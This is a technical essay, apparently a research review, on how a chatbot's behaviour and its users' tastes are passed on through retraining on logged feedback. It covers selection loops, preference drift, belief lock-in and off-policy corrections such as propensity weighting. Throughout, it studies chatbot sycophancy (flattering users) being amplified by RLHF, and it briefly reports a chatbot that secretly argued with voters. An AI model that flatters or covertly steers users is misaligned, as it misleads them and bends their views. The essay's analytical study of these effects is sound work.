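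In an experiment with text, GPT-2 completed sentences from the web, and its completions made up 80% of the new data. One version used beam search, which looks for the most probable completion, and the other sampled from the more probable words. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, used as a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The increase with beam search exceeded the theoretical limit, probably because the assumption about calibration did not hold there.

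Maximising a reward resembles always choosing the most likely answer. If 55% of raters prefer a warm reply to a plain one, a model that matched their choices would be warm 55% of the time, while one that maximised their approval would be warm every time. RLHF usually stops short of that because it penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Chatbots also usually sample their words, but reward training has already shifted the probabilities they sample from, so sampling alone doesn't protect them as it did GPT-2. Taori and Hashimoto did not test models trained on a reward, so this extends their argument beyond their evidence.

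### Repeated selection by users

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse selection directly. They were thinking of image generators that offer four pictures, of which the user picks one, and of datasets that keep only the picks. In their model, the reward r(x) of an output determines how likely people are to pick it, and the next model trains on what they picked. If people choose from a large number of candidates, then after t rounds

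p_t(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(t r(x))

This is the idealised RLHF formula that Shapira and colleagues used to study sycophancy, with the number of rounds in place of the strength of training. Retraining on people's favourites is therefore equivalent to RLHF with a penalty that weakens with each round.

Over many rounds of retraining, a slight preference is enough to decide which reply dominates. If two replies are equally common at first and one has a reward 0.1 higher, people choose that one about 52.5% of the time. The preferred reply makes up 73% of the output after ten rounds and 99% after fifty. In the long run, only the outputs people like most remain. If the developer mixes real data into each round, the model stays closer to that data while still gaining some reward.

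If users' tastes stay fixed, the first model's influence persists where users are indifferent, and their preferences override it everywhere else. Selection never changes the relative proportions of outputs with exactly equal rewards. In the earlier example, a chatbot praised 90% of drafts although users liked praise and criticism equally. Under this kind of training, its successors would keep praising 90% of drafts indefinitely.

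In practice, users share control with the developer. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) let an owner and the public take turns selecting outputs, again with fixed preferences. If the two share any favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them, partly because the set-up has the owner filter first in every round. They also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no selection process of this type can simultaneously keep the outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model. A developer who wants to serve both sides fairly and preserve variety must therefore accept some dependence on the first model.

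Experiments with language models suggest that selection matters more than imitation. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeated supervised fine-tuning on a model's own output usually left a trait as strong as before or weakened it. When a trait did grow, the model's output also collapsed, and the growth generally disappeared with a different random seed. Direct preference optimisation on feedback that favoured a trait could easily amplify it, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model instead of continuing from the latest one. This fits Ferbach's formula, in which growth comes from applying each selection on top of all the previous ones.

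Amplification can also level off. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes repeated RLHF in which a bias spread to nearly all responses and then stopped growing, because both the preferred and the rejected responses showed it. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which retraining language models on synthetic data, with feedback from deployment, also systematically amplified a preference bias.

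### When users' tastes follow the model

All of these analyses of selection assume that people's tastes stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes change as well. They describe each output x by a list of features, φ(x), which might record its tone or topic. A matching list, w, records how much users currently like each feature. The reward of an output is the product w·φ(x), so it is high when the output has the features that users like. Each round then has three steps:

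1. **Curation:** The model produces several candidates, and users choose among them with probabilities proportional to e^(τ w·φ(x)). A larger τ means that they choose more decisively.
2. **Retraining:** The next model learns from a mixture of reference data and the chosen outputs:

   p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p_t(x) H_t(x)

   Here η is the share of chosen outputs in the training data, and H_t(x) is the factor by which users' choices made x more common. With many candidates, H_t(x) is e^(τ w·φ(x)) divided by its average over all the model's outputs.
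3. **Drift:** Users' tastes move towards the average features of the new model's output:

   w_{t+1} = (1 − κ) w_t + κ × (average of φ(x) under p_{t+1})

   The number κ sets how quickly tastes follow.

A simple example is a chatbot that can only praise or criticise. Users like both equally at first, the two replies have no features in common, and the chatbot praises 60% of the time. Here τ is 1, κ is 0.1, and the developer trains only on chosen outputs. If tastes were fixed, the share of praise would stay at 60%. With drift, users come to like what they see more of and choose it more often, so the next model produces more of it. The share of praise reaches 80% after ten rounds and 99.7% after twenty. If the chatbot had started with 60% criticism, it would have ended up almost always criticising.

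If half of each training set is reference data with equal amounts of praise and criticism, the share of praise falls to 51% within four rounds and continues towards 50%. Drift still happens, but the reference data outweighs it.

Wei and colleagues prove general versions of both results. When η is 1, all the training data are chosen model output, and the system can settle on any single output, with tastes that match it. It is certain to settle on an output that starts with a large enough lead. When η is small enough, the system has only one resting point and reaches it from any starting model and any initial tastes.

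The guarantees are much narrower than the example might suggest. For outputs with no features in common, the lock-in theorem applies only if one of them already accounts for more than 87.5% of what the model produces and users' tastes are already close to it. The result for reference data is even stricter, and with τ at 1 it covers only mixtures in which chosen outputs make up well under 1% of the training data. With τ at 5, the value in most of the experiments, that share must be below one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues note that these are worst-case figures and that higher shares can work in practice, as they do in the example with praise. But developers can't use the theorem to determine how much reference data is enough.

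Their experiments with simulated users show the general pattern. An image generator initially produced ten kinds of picture, about 10% of them aeroplanes, and the users wanted only aeroplanes. After 20 rounds of training only on pictures the users chose, more than 95% of its output was aeroplanes. When the users began by wanting only cats, cats dominated instead. When reference data made up 50% of the training data, aeroplanes levelled off at around half of the output. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds stayed close to equal, whatever the users had first wanted. GPT-2 behaved similarly with news articles. When users preferred sport and there were no reference data, sport passed 90% of its output within ten rounds.

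These experiments provide little evidence about drift itself. The simulated users had an extreme preference from the start, and κ was only 0.01, so their tastes changed little, and by about the same amount, in every condition. The researchers attribute the differences between conditions to the amount of reference data, not to changes in taste. When they raised κ to 0.3, drift at first slowed the takeover, because tastes moved towards the model's still varied output. The experiments therefore confirm that selection concentrates a model's output and that reference data restrain it. The claim that changing tastes can start a takeover where there was no preference before rests on the equations.

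### Beliefs that come back as evidence

Qiu and colleagues, who looked for falling diversity in WildChat, also proved a theorem about beliefs. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new, noisy observation and combines it with everything they have seen so far. They also consult the AI, which bases its estimate on what people believed in the previous round. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value.

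People in this model make one mistake. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. The AI makes the same mistake about them. Whatever the group believed before therefore comes back as apparent confirmation. On a full trip from the AI to the people and back, confidence in the old belief is multiplied by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, the shared estimate eventually reaches the truth, but if it is above 1, the estimate settles on a wrong value with probability 1. With a hundred people, the number exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

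Above the threshold, new observations keep arriving but matter less and less. Suppose that the AI and each of a hundred people give each other a weight of 0.11, so that each full trip, which takes two rounds, multiplies confidence by 1.21. After a hundred rounds, confidence in the first beliefs has grown about 14,000-fold, while the evidence from each person's own observations has grown only a hundredfold.

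"Wrong" means only that the estimate doesn't settle on exactly the right value. Its final error depends on the errors in the early observations, and those could be small if many people contributed observations. The theorem shows that an early error can become permanent, but not that it will be large.

The threshold also depends on how much weight the AI gives each person. With λ₁ fixed, more people always make lock-in easier, since each adds to the AI's confidence. If the AI instead averaged across people, giving each a weight of 1 / (N − 1), the threshold would become λ₂ = 1, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each member tends to fall as a group gets larger, so the figure of 0.1 should not be applied to a chatbot with millions of users.

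They also simulated the process with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1 Nano, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the agents' own beliefs. On all four topics, the agents converged on one end of the range of opinion. But the agents received no new evidence about the topics, and the instructions told them how much to trust the authority. The simulation shows how language models behave under those instructions, and people may behave differently.

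### Why the results differ

These analyses seem to disagree about whether influence fades, mostly because they differ in what stays independent of past models.

| Analysis | What past models cannot change | What happens to an early model's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt | A part of every outcome, with constant weight | Fades if β is less than 1 + δ |
| Taori and Hashimoto | The inputs, and people's share of the labels | Stays within a fixed limit |
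| Ferbach and colleagues, no real data | People's tastes | Persists only among the best-liked outputs |
| Wei and colleagues, no reference data | Nothing | Can take over completely |
| Wei and colleagues, enough reference data | The reference data | Fades |
| Qiu and colleagues, above the threshold | New observations, with shrinking weight | Persists |

Hardt's result and the lock-in theorem are the hardest pair to reconcile, since both include an independent signal that never stops. Hardt's condition for mixtures of human and model-written text explains the difference. Influence disappears only if the independent signal's shares, added up over all rounds, grow without limit. Above the threshold in the lock-in theorem, people's own observations make up a rapidly shrinking share of their total confidence, so the sum of those shares is finite. Some of the first round's error therefore remains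 forever, as it does when a developer halves its supply of human text each round.

### Which assumptions fit chatbots?

Influence is most likely to fade when developers train on large amounts of material besides their logs, as the big developers do. But this material may not be independent of earlier models, because web text now includes a good deal of chatbot output and writing by people who use chatbots, and annotators may use chatbots too. The outside material also affects some behaviours more than others. For example, old web text may have little effect on how warmly a chatbot replies if users' ratings determine that.

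Taori and Hashimoto assume that the model never affects the inputs, which is reasonable for photo labels but not for a chatbot, whose answers influence what users ask next. Hardt allows the mix of inputs to change freely, as long as every kind of input still occurs and the model can fit each kind separately. Real models use the same weights for all prompts, so a change in how often people ask one kind of question can affect the answers to other kinds.

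Hardt's main recursion also assumes that people react only to the latest model. But chatbot users remember earlier versions, and their tastes may have formed over several of them. The equations from Wei and colleagues include this memory but assume a single set of tastes for the whole population. If some users grow fonder of flattery while others tire of it, the average might barely change even as the two groups diverge. Wei and colleagues describe a version with several groups but have not yet analysed its long-run behaviour.

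People's tastes may not always move towards what a model produces. In some experiments, people picked up a model's bias or slant, but the voters whose chatbot secretly argued with them became less keen to use it. If people react against a behaviour, β is negative. In Hardt's recursion, each model then errs in the opposite direction from the last, and the errors die out as long as β is greater than −(1 + δ).

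The lock-in theorem rests on the least tested assumption, that people count a chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation. This is plausible, since few users know what their chatbot learned from people like them, but Qiu and colleagues do not test it. Their AI also receives everyone's belief in every round, whereas real users rarely mention, for example, their political opinions. Double counting seems most likely for beliefs that come up constantly in conversation.

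Developers retrain at very different rates. Ten rounds would take most of a year at the pace of Meta's character models and about two days at Cursor's. A five-hour round like Cursor's gives a model little time to change its users, so its β for slow changes in taste is presumably tiny, and results per round can't be compared between companies. Knowing β for a particular behaviour would settle whether influence grows, persists or fades in a given chatbot. In principle, a developer could calculate β from three successive models if the strength of the feedback stayed constant, but that is doubtful while users are still changing.

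## What can off-policy correction remove?

Off-policy correction can remove the effect of the predecessor's choices about what to say. It weights each logged example so that responses the predecessor rarely gave count for more. The basic method, inverse propensity weighting, comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for sampling some groups more heavily than others. It works well when there are only a few possible responses, but is much harder to apply to whole passages of text.

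Suppose a predecessor has 1,000 similar conversations and gives a flattering answer in 900 and a plain answer in 100. Users approve of 450 of the flattering answers (50%) and 60 of the plain ones (60%). A successor that imitates the 510 approved answers will still flatter people 88% of the time, because 450 of those answers are flattering.

The correction counts each approved answer as one divided by its propensity. A flattering answer, with a propensity of 0.9, counts as 1.11 answers, and a plain answer, with a propensity of 0.1, counts as 10. The weighted totals are 500 for flattering answers and 600 for plain ones, so a successor trained on the weighted answers will flatter people 500 / 1,100 = 45% of the time.

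That figure depends only on the two approval rates, not on how often the predecessor flattered. If the predecessor had given 100 flattering answers and 900 plain ones, users would have approved of about 50 and 540, and the weighted totals would again have been 500 and 600. Without weights, imitating approved answers would take 13 rounds to bring flattery down from 90% to 46%.

### Why the weights work

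The same idea lets a developer use an old model's log to estimate how users would react to a new model. For n logged examples, the estimate is

V = (1/n) × the sum of r × π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where r is the user's reaction, π is the new model and π₀ is the predecessor. Write p(x) for how often prompt x occurs and r̄(x, y) for users' average reaction to response y. Since the predecessor gives that response with probability π₀(y | x), the expected value of the estimate is

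Σ p(x) π₀(y | x) × [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] × r̄(x, y) = Σ p(x) π(y | x) r̄(x, y)

with both sums running over all prompts and responses. The predecessor's probabilities cancel, which leaves the average reaction that the new model would receive. In the example, a model that always gave plain answers would have a weight of 0 for each flattering answer and 1 / 0.1 = 10 for each plain one. The estimate is 60 × 10 / 1,000, or 60% approval, as it should be.

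The cancellation works only if the predecessor had some chance of giving every response the new model might give. The developer must also know the propensities, and Swaminathan and Joachims recommend recording them while the old system is running. Because p(x) and r̄(x, y) are the same on both sides of the equation, the method assumes the new model will get the same prompts and reactions. The weights do not change the approval rates of 50% and 60%, even if the predecessor helped to shape them.

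### Reducing the variance

Weighted estimates can be very unreliable. If the predecessor gave a plain answer only once in 1,000 conversations, each plain answer would have a weight of 1,000. A log of 1,000 conversations might contain one plain answer, and the estimated approval of an always-plain model would then be either 0% or 100%. If the log contained two and users liked both, the estimate would be 200%. As propensities approach zero, the variance grows without limit.

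Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 5, the 60 approved plain answers in the original example would count as 300 instead of 600, and the successor would flatter people 500 / 800 = 62.5% of the time, compared with 88% under plain imitation and 45% with uncapped weights. When the reward is approval, clipping undervalues the responses that the predecessor rarely gave, so it restores part of the influence that the weights were meant to remove.

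Self-normalising divides the weighted sum of reactions by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Suppose the predecessor happened to give 120 plain answers instead of 100, and users liked 72 of them. The ordinary estimate for an always-plain model would rise to 72%, but the self-normalised estimate would stay at 60%. This introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

Self-normalising is also a remedy for "propensity overfitting", according to *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019). A learner searching for the policy with the highest estimated reward can raise an ordinary estimate by giving more probability to the logged responses, regardless of how good they are. Dividing by the sum of the weights largely cancels that gain.

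Self-normalising is not a safe default everywhere. In tests on synthetic data, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found that it reduced the error in some cases with very large weights, made little difference in others and sometimes increased the error slightly. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a setting in which it fails because the policy chooses from a continuous range. A learner can then shrink the sum of the weights by moving to or beyond the edge of what the old system tried, which raises the estimate without any evidence that the new choices are better.

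A reward model is another way to correct for the excess of flattering answers. Fitted to the example's log, it would estimate approval at 50% for flattering answers and 60% for plain ones, however many there are of each. Having few plain answers makes the 60% estimate less certain but does not bias it, provided that the model can treat the two kinds of answer separately. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, so they can be badly wrong about responses that the predecessor seldom gave. This is probably how Meta's assistant, which was trained on heart reactions, learned to say goodbye at the wrong times.

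Doubly robust estimation combines a reward model with weights. If R̂(x, y) is the reward model's prediction and w is the weight π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), the estimate is the average over the log of

Σ π(y′ | x) R̂(x, y′) + w × (r − R̂(x, y))

The sum over all possible responses y′ is the reaction the reward model predicts for the new model. The other term uses the logged reactions to correct this prediction. Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts 50% approval for plain answers. Users approved of 60 of the 100 plain answers, 10 more than predicted. With a weight of 10, these 10 extra approvals add 10 × 10 / 1,000, or 10 percentage points, to the predicted 50%, so the estimate is again 60%.

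According to *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), this estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model's predictions are accurate. It also usually has lower variance, because the large weights multiply only the prediction errors. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) concludes that the technique "virtually always improves on" ordinary inverse propensity weighting.

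Here is how the methods compare for a model that always gives plain answers and has a true approval rate of 60%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate from 1,000 logged conversations.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 60% | 7.5 points |
| Weights capped at 5 | 30% | 3.8 points |
| Self-normalised weights | About 60% | 4.9 points |
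| Doubly robust, with a reward model that predicts 50% | 60% | 5.0 points |

Clipping gives the smallest standard error but by far the worst estimate. A developer who relied on it would rank the always-plain model below an always-flattering one, whose estimate would stay at 50% because its weights are below the cap.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) warns that its estimates stay unbiased only if the new policy does not depend on the logged examples used to evaluate it. A developer who trains a successor on a log should therefore set aside part of the log for evaluation. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) proves that doubly robust estimates remain unbiased even when the logging policy learned from earlier data, as long as the reward predictions for each example use only what came before it. So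 the estimates are not biased merely because each predecessor learned from the one before.

### What weighting achieved in recommender systems

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied these methods to recommendations by treating each one like a drug in a medical study. The outcome is the user's rating, and most outcomes are missing because most users never rate most items. People tend to rate things they like, so the ratings that exist are unusually high.

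The team first used a set of film ratings in which they had filled in every missing value, so they knew the true ratings. They revealed 5% of the ratings, favouring high ones, and compared two flawed sets of predictions. The first gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one, and the second gave five stars to the same number of films whose true rating was four. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Estimates from unweighted data were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better, while estimates from weighted data were correct.

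They then trained models on real ratings of items that users had chosen themselves, and tested the models on ratings of randomly chosen items. With 300,000 ratings of songs on Yahoo, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In a smaller study, in which 290 people shopped for a coat in a simulated online store, it reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093. The users themselves largely chose which items they rated in these datasets, so the results are good evidence for weighting in general but weaker evidence that it can remove an earlier system's influence.

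Schnabel and colleagues had to estimate the propensities in both datasets. For the songs, they compared the self-chosen ratings with a small sample of ratings of random songs. Estimates do not have to be very accurate to help. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* derives a rough condition for sparse networks. Weighting reduces the bias if every estimated propensity lies between π / (2 − π) and 1, where π is the true value. For a true propensity of 0.1, any estimate above about 0.053 is accurate enough. Overestimates weaken the correction, but estimates below about half the true value can make the result worse than no correction.

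### YouTube

The best evidence from a product in use comes from Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. They worked on one of the models that pick candidate videos for YouTube's home page and the panel beside each video. The model chose from millions of videos and learned from the logs of several earlier recommenders.

In a small simulation, ten items have rewards of 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst items most often. Without correction, the new system chooses each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old system showed it, the same arithmetic that gave 88% flattery. It mostly picks items in the middle of the range and chooses the best item only 4.5% of the time, no more often than the worst. With the correction, it learns to choose the best item every time.

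The YouTube team could not record propensities, because they did not control all the earlier recommenders and some always made the same choice in the same situation. They trained a second part of the network to predict what the mixture of old systems would show, and used its predictions as propensities. They capped the importance weights at about 20.

In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidates that came from outside the videos the uncorrected model favoured most. It therefore greatly reduced the tendency to recommend videos just because earlier systems had recommended them. People viewed 0.53% more videos, but the time they spent watching did not change significantly. Chen and colleagues interpret this as greater enjoyment, but it could also mean that people gave up on more videos or chose shorter ones.

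A later version accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once. The ordinary correction looks for the single best video, while the new one stops promoting a video once it is likely to appear somewhere on the page. This raised viewing time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the gains from successive tests can't simply be added, because each improved system became the baseline for the next.

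The team also tested a looser cap of about 150, which should have removed more of the old systems' influence. Even with YouTube's enormous logs, viewing time fell by 0.52%, probably because the model learned too much from a few videos that the old systems were unlikely to recommend but that happened to do well.

### Correcting round after round

YouTube's tests each lasted only a few days. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, study a recommender that retrains repeatedly on all the data collected so far. They observe that past ratings influence the next recommendations only through the model's current estimate of what users like. The right propensity is therefore the probability of a recommendation given that estimate. The operator can compute it because they have the estimate and know how the system turns it into recommendations.

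Recommenders often avoid showing someone the same item twice, which gives repeat recommendations a propensity of zero. The method fills these gaps with reactions to the same item from other rounds. This requires users' reactions to stay the same across rounds, so the method would not work as it stands if their tastes were changing. The paper suggests letting the rating model vary over time but does not test that version.

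In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier method. Weighting items only by their popularity barely helped, with an error of 1.990. *DPR* suggests this is because an item's popularity reflects exposure accumulated over many rounds and is a poor guide to its current propensity.

In other simulations, Krauth and colleagues found that models trained on randomly chosen items were still more accurate in most cases than models trained on corrected data. Weighting can make a biased sample resemble a random one on average, but it cannot supply as much information about the items that the old system neglected. The correction made users' recommendations less alike in one simulation and more alike in another, where training on random items also made them more alike. Removing the predecessor's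 influence doesn't guarantee more variety, since some of the similarity may come from the model's design or from what people like.

### Police patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police where it predicts crime. Officers find crime only where they go, and their findings become the next training data. In a simple mathematical model, if 10% of patrols find a crime in one area and 11% do in another, the software eventually sends every patrol to the second area.

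The correction discards records instead of weighting them. If the software sends police to one area 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time, the correction drops 90% of the crimes they find in the first area and 10% of those they find in the second. In the flattery example, dropping 90% of the approved flattering answers leaves 45, and dropping 10% of the approved plain ones leaves 54, so the flattering share is again 45% (45 / 99). The drawback is that only 99 of the 510 approved answers remain.

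The researchers tested the correction in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland. If patrols were sent in proportion to crime, 56.7% would go to the area with more crime of the two simulated. In the simple model, the uncorrected software eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected version settled near 56.7%. When the researchers applied the same correction to PredPol, a commercial system, its predictions also hovered around the correct value but remained noisy.

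Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the software sends police, so they are a kind of reference data. Giving them as much weight as the crimes found by patrols reduced the error but did not remove it. The correction for this mixture filtered only the patrols' findings. It also gave full weight to residents' reports from whichever area the police had not visited, because the original weighting undercounted crime there. A chatbot developer who mixes logs with reference data would likewise apply propensity weights only to the logs.

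These simulations assume that patrols find crime at its true rate and that their presence does not change how much crime there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data are skewed and that this might make the correction fail.

### From a few choices to whole texts

A chat model's response consists of many tokens, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

w = [π(token 1) / π₀(token 1)] × [π(token 2) / π₀(token 2)] × ...

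Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the successor gives every token in a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the predecessor did, for example 0.42 instead of 0.40. The two models are nearly identical at each step, but the weight of the whole response is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A conversation with ten such responses would have a weight of around 10^42. If every token in the single response were 5% less likely instead, its weight would be about 0.000035.

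The weights must average one, so a few responses will have enormous weights while most have weights near zero. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a typical token's probability differs by about 20% between the two models. A million logged responses of 200 tokens would then contain roughly as much information as 335 responses from the successor. Even a developer who saved every propensity would gain little from an exact correction unless the successor was extremely close to its predecessor.

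Recommenders have a milder version of this problem, because one recommendation affects what a user does next. An exact correction for a session would include the ratios for other recommendations too. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current video and accepted some bias. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) avoids part of that bias by multiplying the ratios over several steps, using an estimated logging policy. However, a session has far fewer recommendations than a chatbot's answer has tokens.

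Developers could make the weights more manageable by grouping responses, as in the flattery example, which uses one propensity for all flattering answers and another for all plain ones. But this assumes that users would like the successor's flattering answers as often as they liked the predecessor's. If the successor flatters more subtly, the old approval rate no longer applies.

### What clipping does in current training

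Reinforcement learning for language models already uses ratios of token probabilities, mostly for a narrower purpose. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and related methods, the model writes a batch of responses and training then makes several updates from that batch. After the first update, the model no longer matches the copy that wrote the responses. For each token, PPO therefore maximises

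min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the copy, and A is how much better the response did than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. With that value, training stops raising the probability of a token in a good response once ρ reaches 1.2.

The importance ratios correct for the lag between two versions of the same model, which are often only minutes or hours apart. The denominator uses the older of these versions, not the deployed predecessor whose log supplied the prompts. If those prompts contain the predecessor's earlier replies, or if the reward model learned from reactions to them, the ratios don't correct for that influence. A separate ratio for each token also ignores changes in how likely the preceding tokens were. That omission matters little when the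 two versions are close, but it could matter a great deal between generations.

A developer could put the predecessor's probabilities in the denominator and train directly on its log, but clipping would then keep the successor close to the predecessor. Suppose the predecessor began 10% of its replies with a criticism. Once the successor's probability of opening this way reached 12%, a well-liked reply of this kind would no longer raise it. In ordinary training, the next batch comes from the updated model, so the limit rises to 14.4% and keeps moving, but with a fixed log it stays at 12%. Chen and colleagues ruled out relying on small, repeated updates at YouTube for a related reason. Videos and users' behaviour changed too quickly, and new feedback arrived too slowly.

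### Logged feedback on language models

Some recent work avoids the product over tokens by correcting for a simpler choice. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) considers a system that chooses a language model's prompt for each user or situation. The log records the chosen prompt and the user's reaction to the resulting text, but not how the user would have reacted to text from the other prompts. The aim is to use this partial record to learn a better way of choosing prompts.

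Each example then needs only one ratio, the new probability of choosing that prompt divided by the old probability. If the old system asked for a warm answer 90% of the time and a plain one 10% of the time, the calculation would be the same as in the flattery example. The approach suits a company that wants to adjust how it uses an existing model. It would not fully correct the training of a successor, because a new model would write different text in response to the same prompts.

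Public logs of ChatGPT conversations lack propensities, but a developer could save each token's probability in its own logs. These probabilities would have to match how the product generated text, including its hidden instructions and any setting that made its word choices more or less random. Many chatbots also exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which gives some responses a propensity of exactly zero.

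If the successor instead writes its own responses to the logged prompts, as Meta's character models did, the developer needs no weights to correct for the predecessor's choice of final reply. But the judgements then come from a reward model rather than directly from users, and a reward model fitted to the predecessor's log may be least reliable for responses that the predecessor avoided. Doubly robust estimation would use real user reactions to correct such errors, but for long responses it needs the same enormous weights.

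## What can no reweighting of the logs remove?

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for how often the predecessor wrote each kind of answer, but not for how those answers changed the people who read them. Users of the chatbot that flattered them in 900 of 1,000 conversations at first approved of 50% of its flattering answers and 60% of its plain ones. Suppose that after a year they have grown used to flattery, and in the next 1,000 conversations they approve of 585 of the 900 flattering answers (65%) and 50 of the 100 plain ones (50%).

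A successor that imitates the approved answers will now flatter people 92% of the time (585 / 635), compared with 90% for its predecessor. Weighting brings the totals to 650 flattering answers and 500 plain ones, so a successor trained on the weighted answers will flatter people 57% of the time (650 / 1,150), compared with 45% with the original users.

The weighting has worked correctly. If the company randomly assigned its present users flattering or plain answers, it would find the same approval rates of 65% and 50%. The remaining 11 points are the predecessor's effect on the users themselves.

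### One log, two histories

A second population might always have liked flattery this much. If these people send the same prompts to the same predecessor, all three factors of the log formula (prompts, responses and reactions) match those of the first population after its year of flattery. Any given log is then equally likely to come from either population, so a method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both.

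Without the predecessor, the successor would have flattered the first population 45% of the time and the second 57%. Any single estimate of this rate is therefore wrong by at least 5.5 points for one of them. Collecting more conversations would not help, because both populations would produce the same logs.

Dates and account names in the log rule out some explanations for users' preferences, but not enough to show whether the chatbot shaped them. If approval of flattery rose during the year, people used to like it less, but a rival chatbot could have changed them. If long-standing users like flattery more than newcomers do, the chatbot may have taught them to like it, or people who already liked it may have stayed longer.

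Because a chatbot samples its replies, some users happen to receive less flattery than others. If it flatters in 90% of conversations, about one user in 600 will get five or fewer flattering answers in their first ten conversations. Comparing these users with the rest would show how additional flattery affects people's tastes, provided that the log contains everything that affected the chatbot's choices. But only one user in ten billion would get no flattery in all ten. The most important comparison for inheritance is with people who never encountered the predecessor's flattery, and the log almost certainly contains too few of them for reweighting to help.

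Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a related result about predictions that affect what they predict. A bank that expects someone to default may charge them more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank's model always makes the same prediction for the same kind of applicant, no amount of data can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of being that kind of applicant, unless the bank makes further assumptions. If the model sometimes makes different predictions for similar applicants, and the bank records those predictions, the data determine the effect of each prediction the model had some chance of making. A survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), also treats this problem as an important practical obstacle to learning such effects from observational data.

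Assumptions can replace some of the missing evidence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to learn how users' preferences change and to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change them. The method assumes a model of how preferences lead to choices. Researchers can check its predictions of behaviour, but according to the paper, there is no ground truth for the preferences themselves.

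A developer who knew which history was true would still have to decide whose approval to train on. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if it had already turned him into a conspiracy theorist. They observe that exactly the same mathematics can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. So the choice between 45% and 57% may depend on facts and values that no estimate contains.

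### Responses the predecessor never gave

Suppose a third way to answer the users in the example is to ask what they hope to achieve, which the predecessor never did. The weighted estimate adds up logged reactions, so a response missing from the log contributes zero. If the developer scores approval as 1 and anything else as 0, zero is the worst possible score, and the successor will learn to avoid asking questions. If the developer instead scores approval as 0 and disapproval as −1, flattering answers average −0.35 and plain ones −0.5, while questions still get zero, so the successor will learn to respond only with questions.

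*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the error in the estimate for a new policy comes from the rewards it would have earned on unsupported responses, which the old policy never gave. For example, if scores run from −1 to 0 and 60% of the new policy's responses are unsupported and would each score −1, the estimate can leave out penalties worth 0.6. A policy with a true average of −0.7 can then look as good as one with −0.1. More logs from the old policy would not correct this error.

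They compare three remedies:

- **Restricting the responses:** The new policy may never give an unsupported response.
- **Extrapolating the rewards:** The developer fills the gaps with the lowest possible reward or with a reward model's predictions. Doubly robust estimation does the latter automatically.
- **Restricting the policy:** The new policy may give unsupported responses, but only up to a fixed share of the time.

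To apply the third remedy, the developer needs to know how often a new policy would give unsupported responses. The developer can estimate this from the log, because the average weight π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) and the unsupported share add up to one in expectation. If a new model would ask questions 20% of the time and the old one never did, the weights will average about 0.8. The guarantee for this estimate weakens as the smallest propensity shrinks, so it is of little use for whole texts, whose propensities are tiny.

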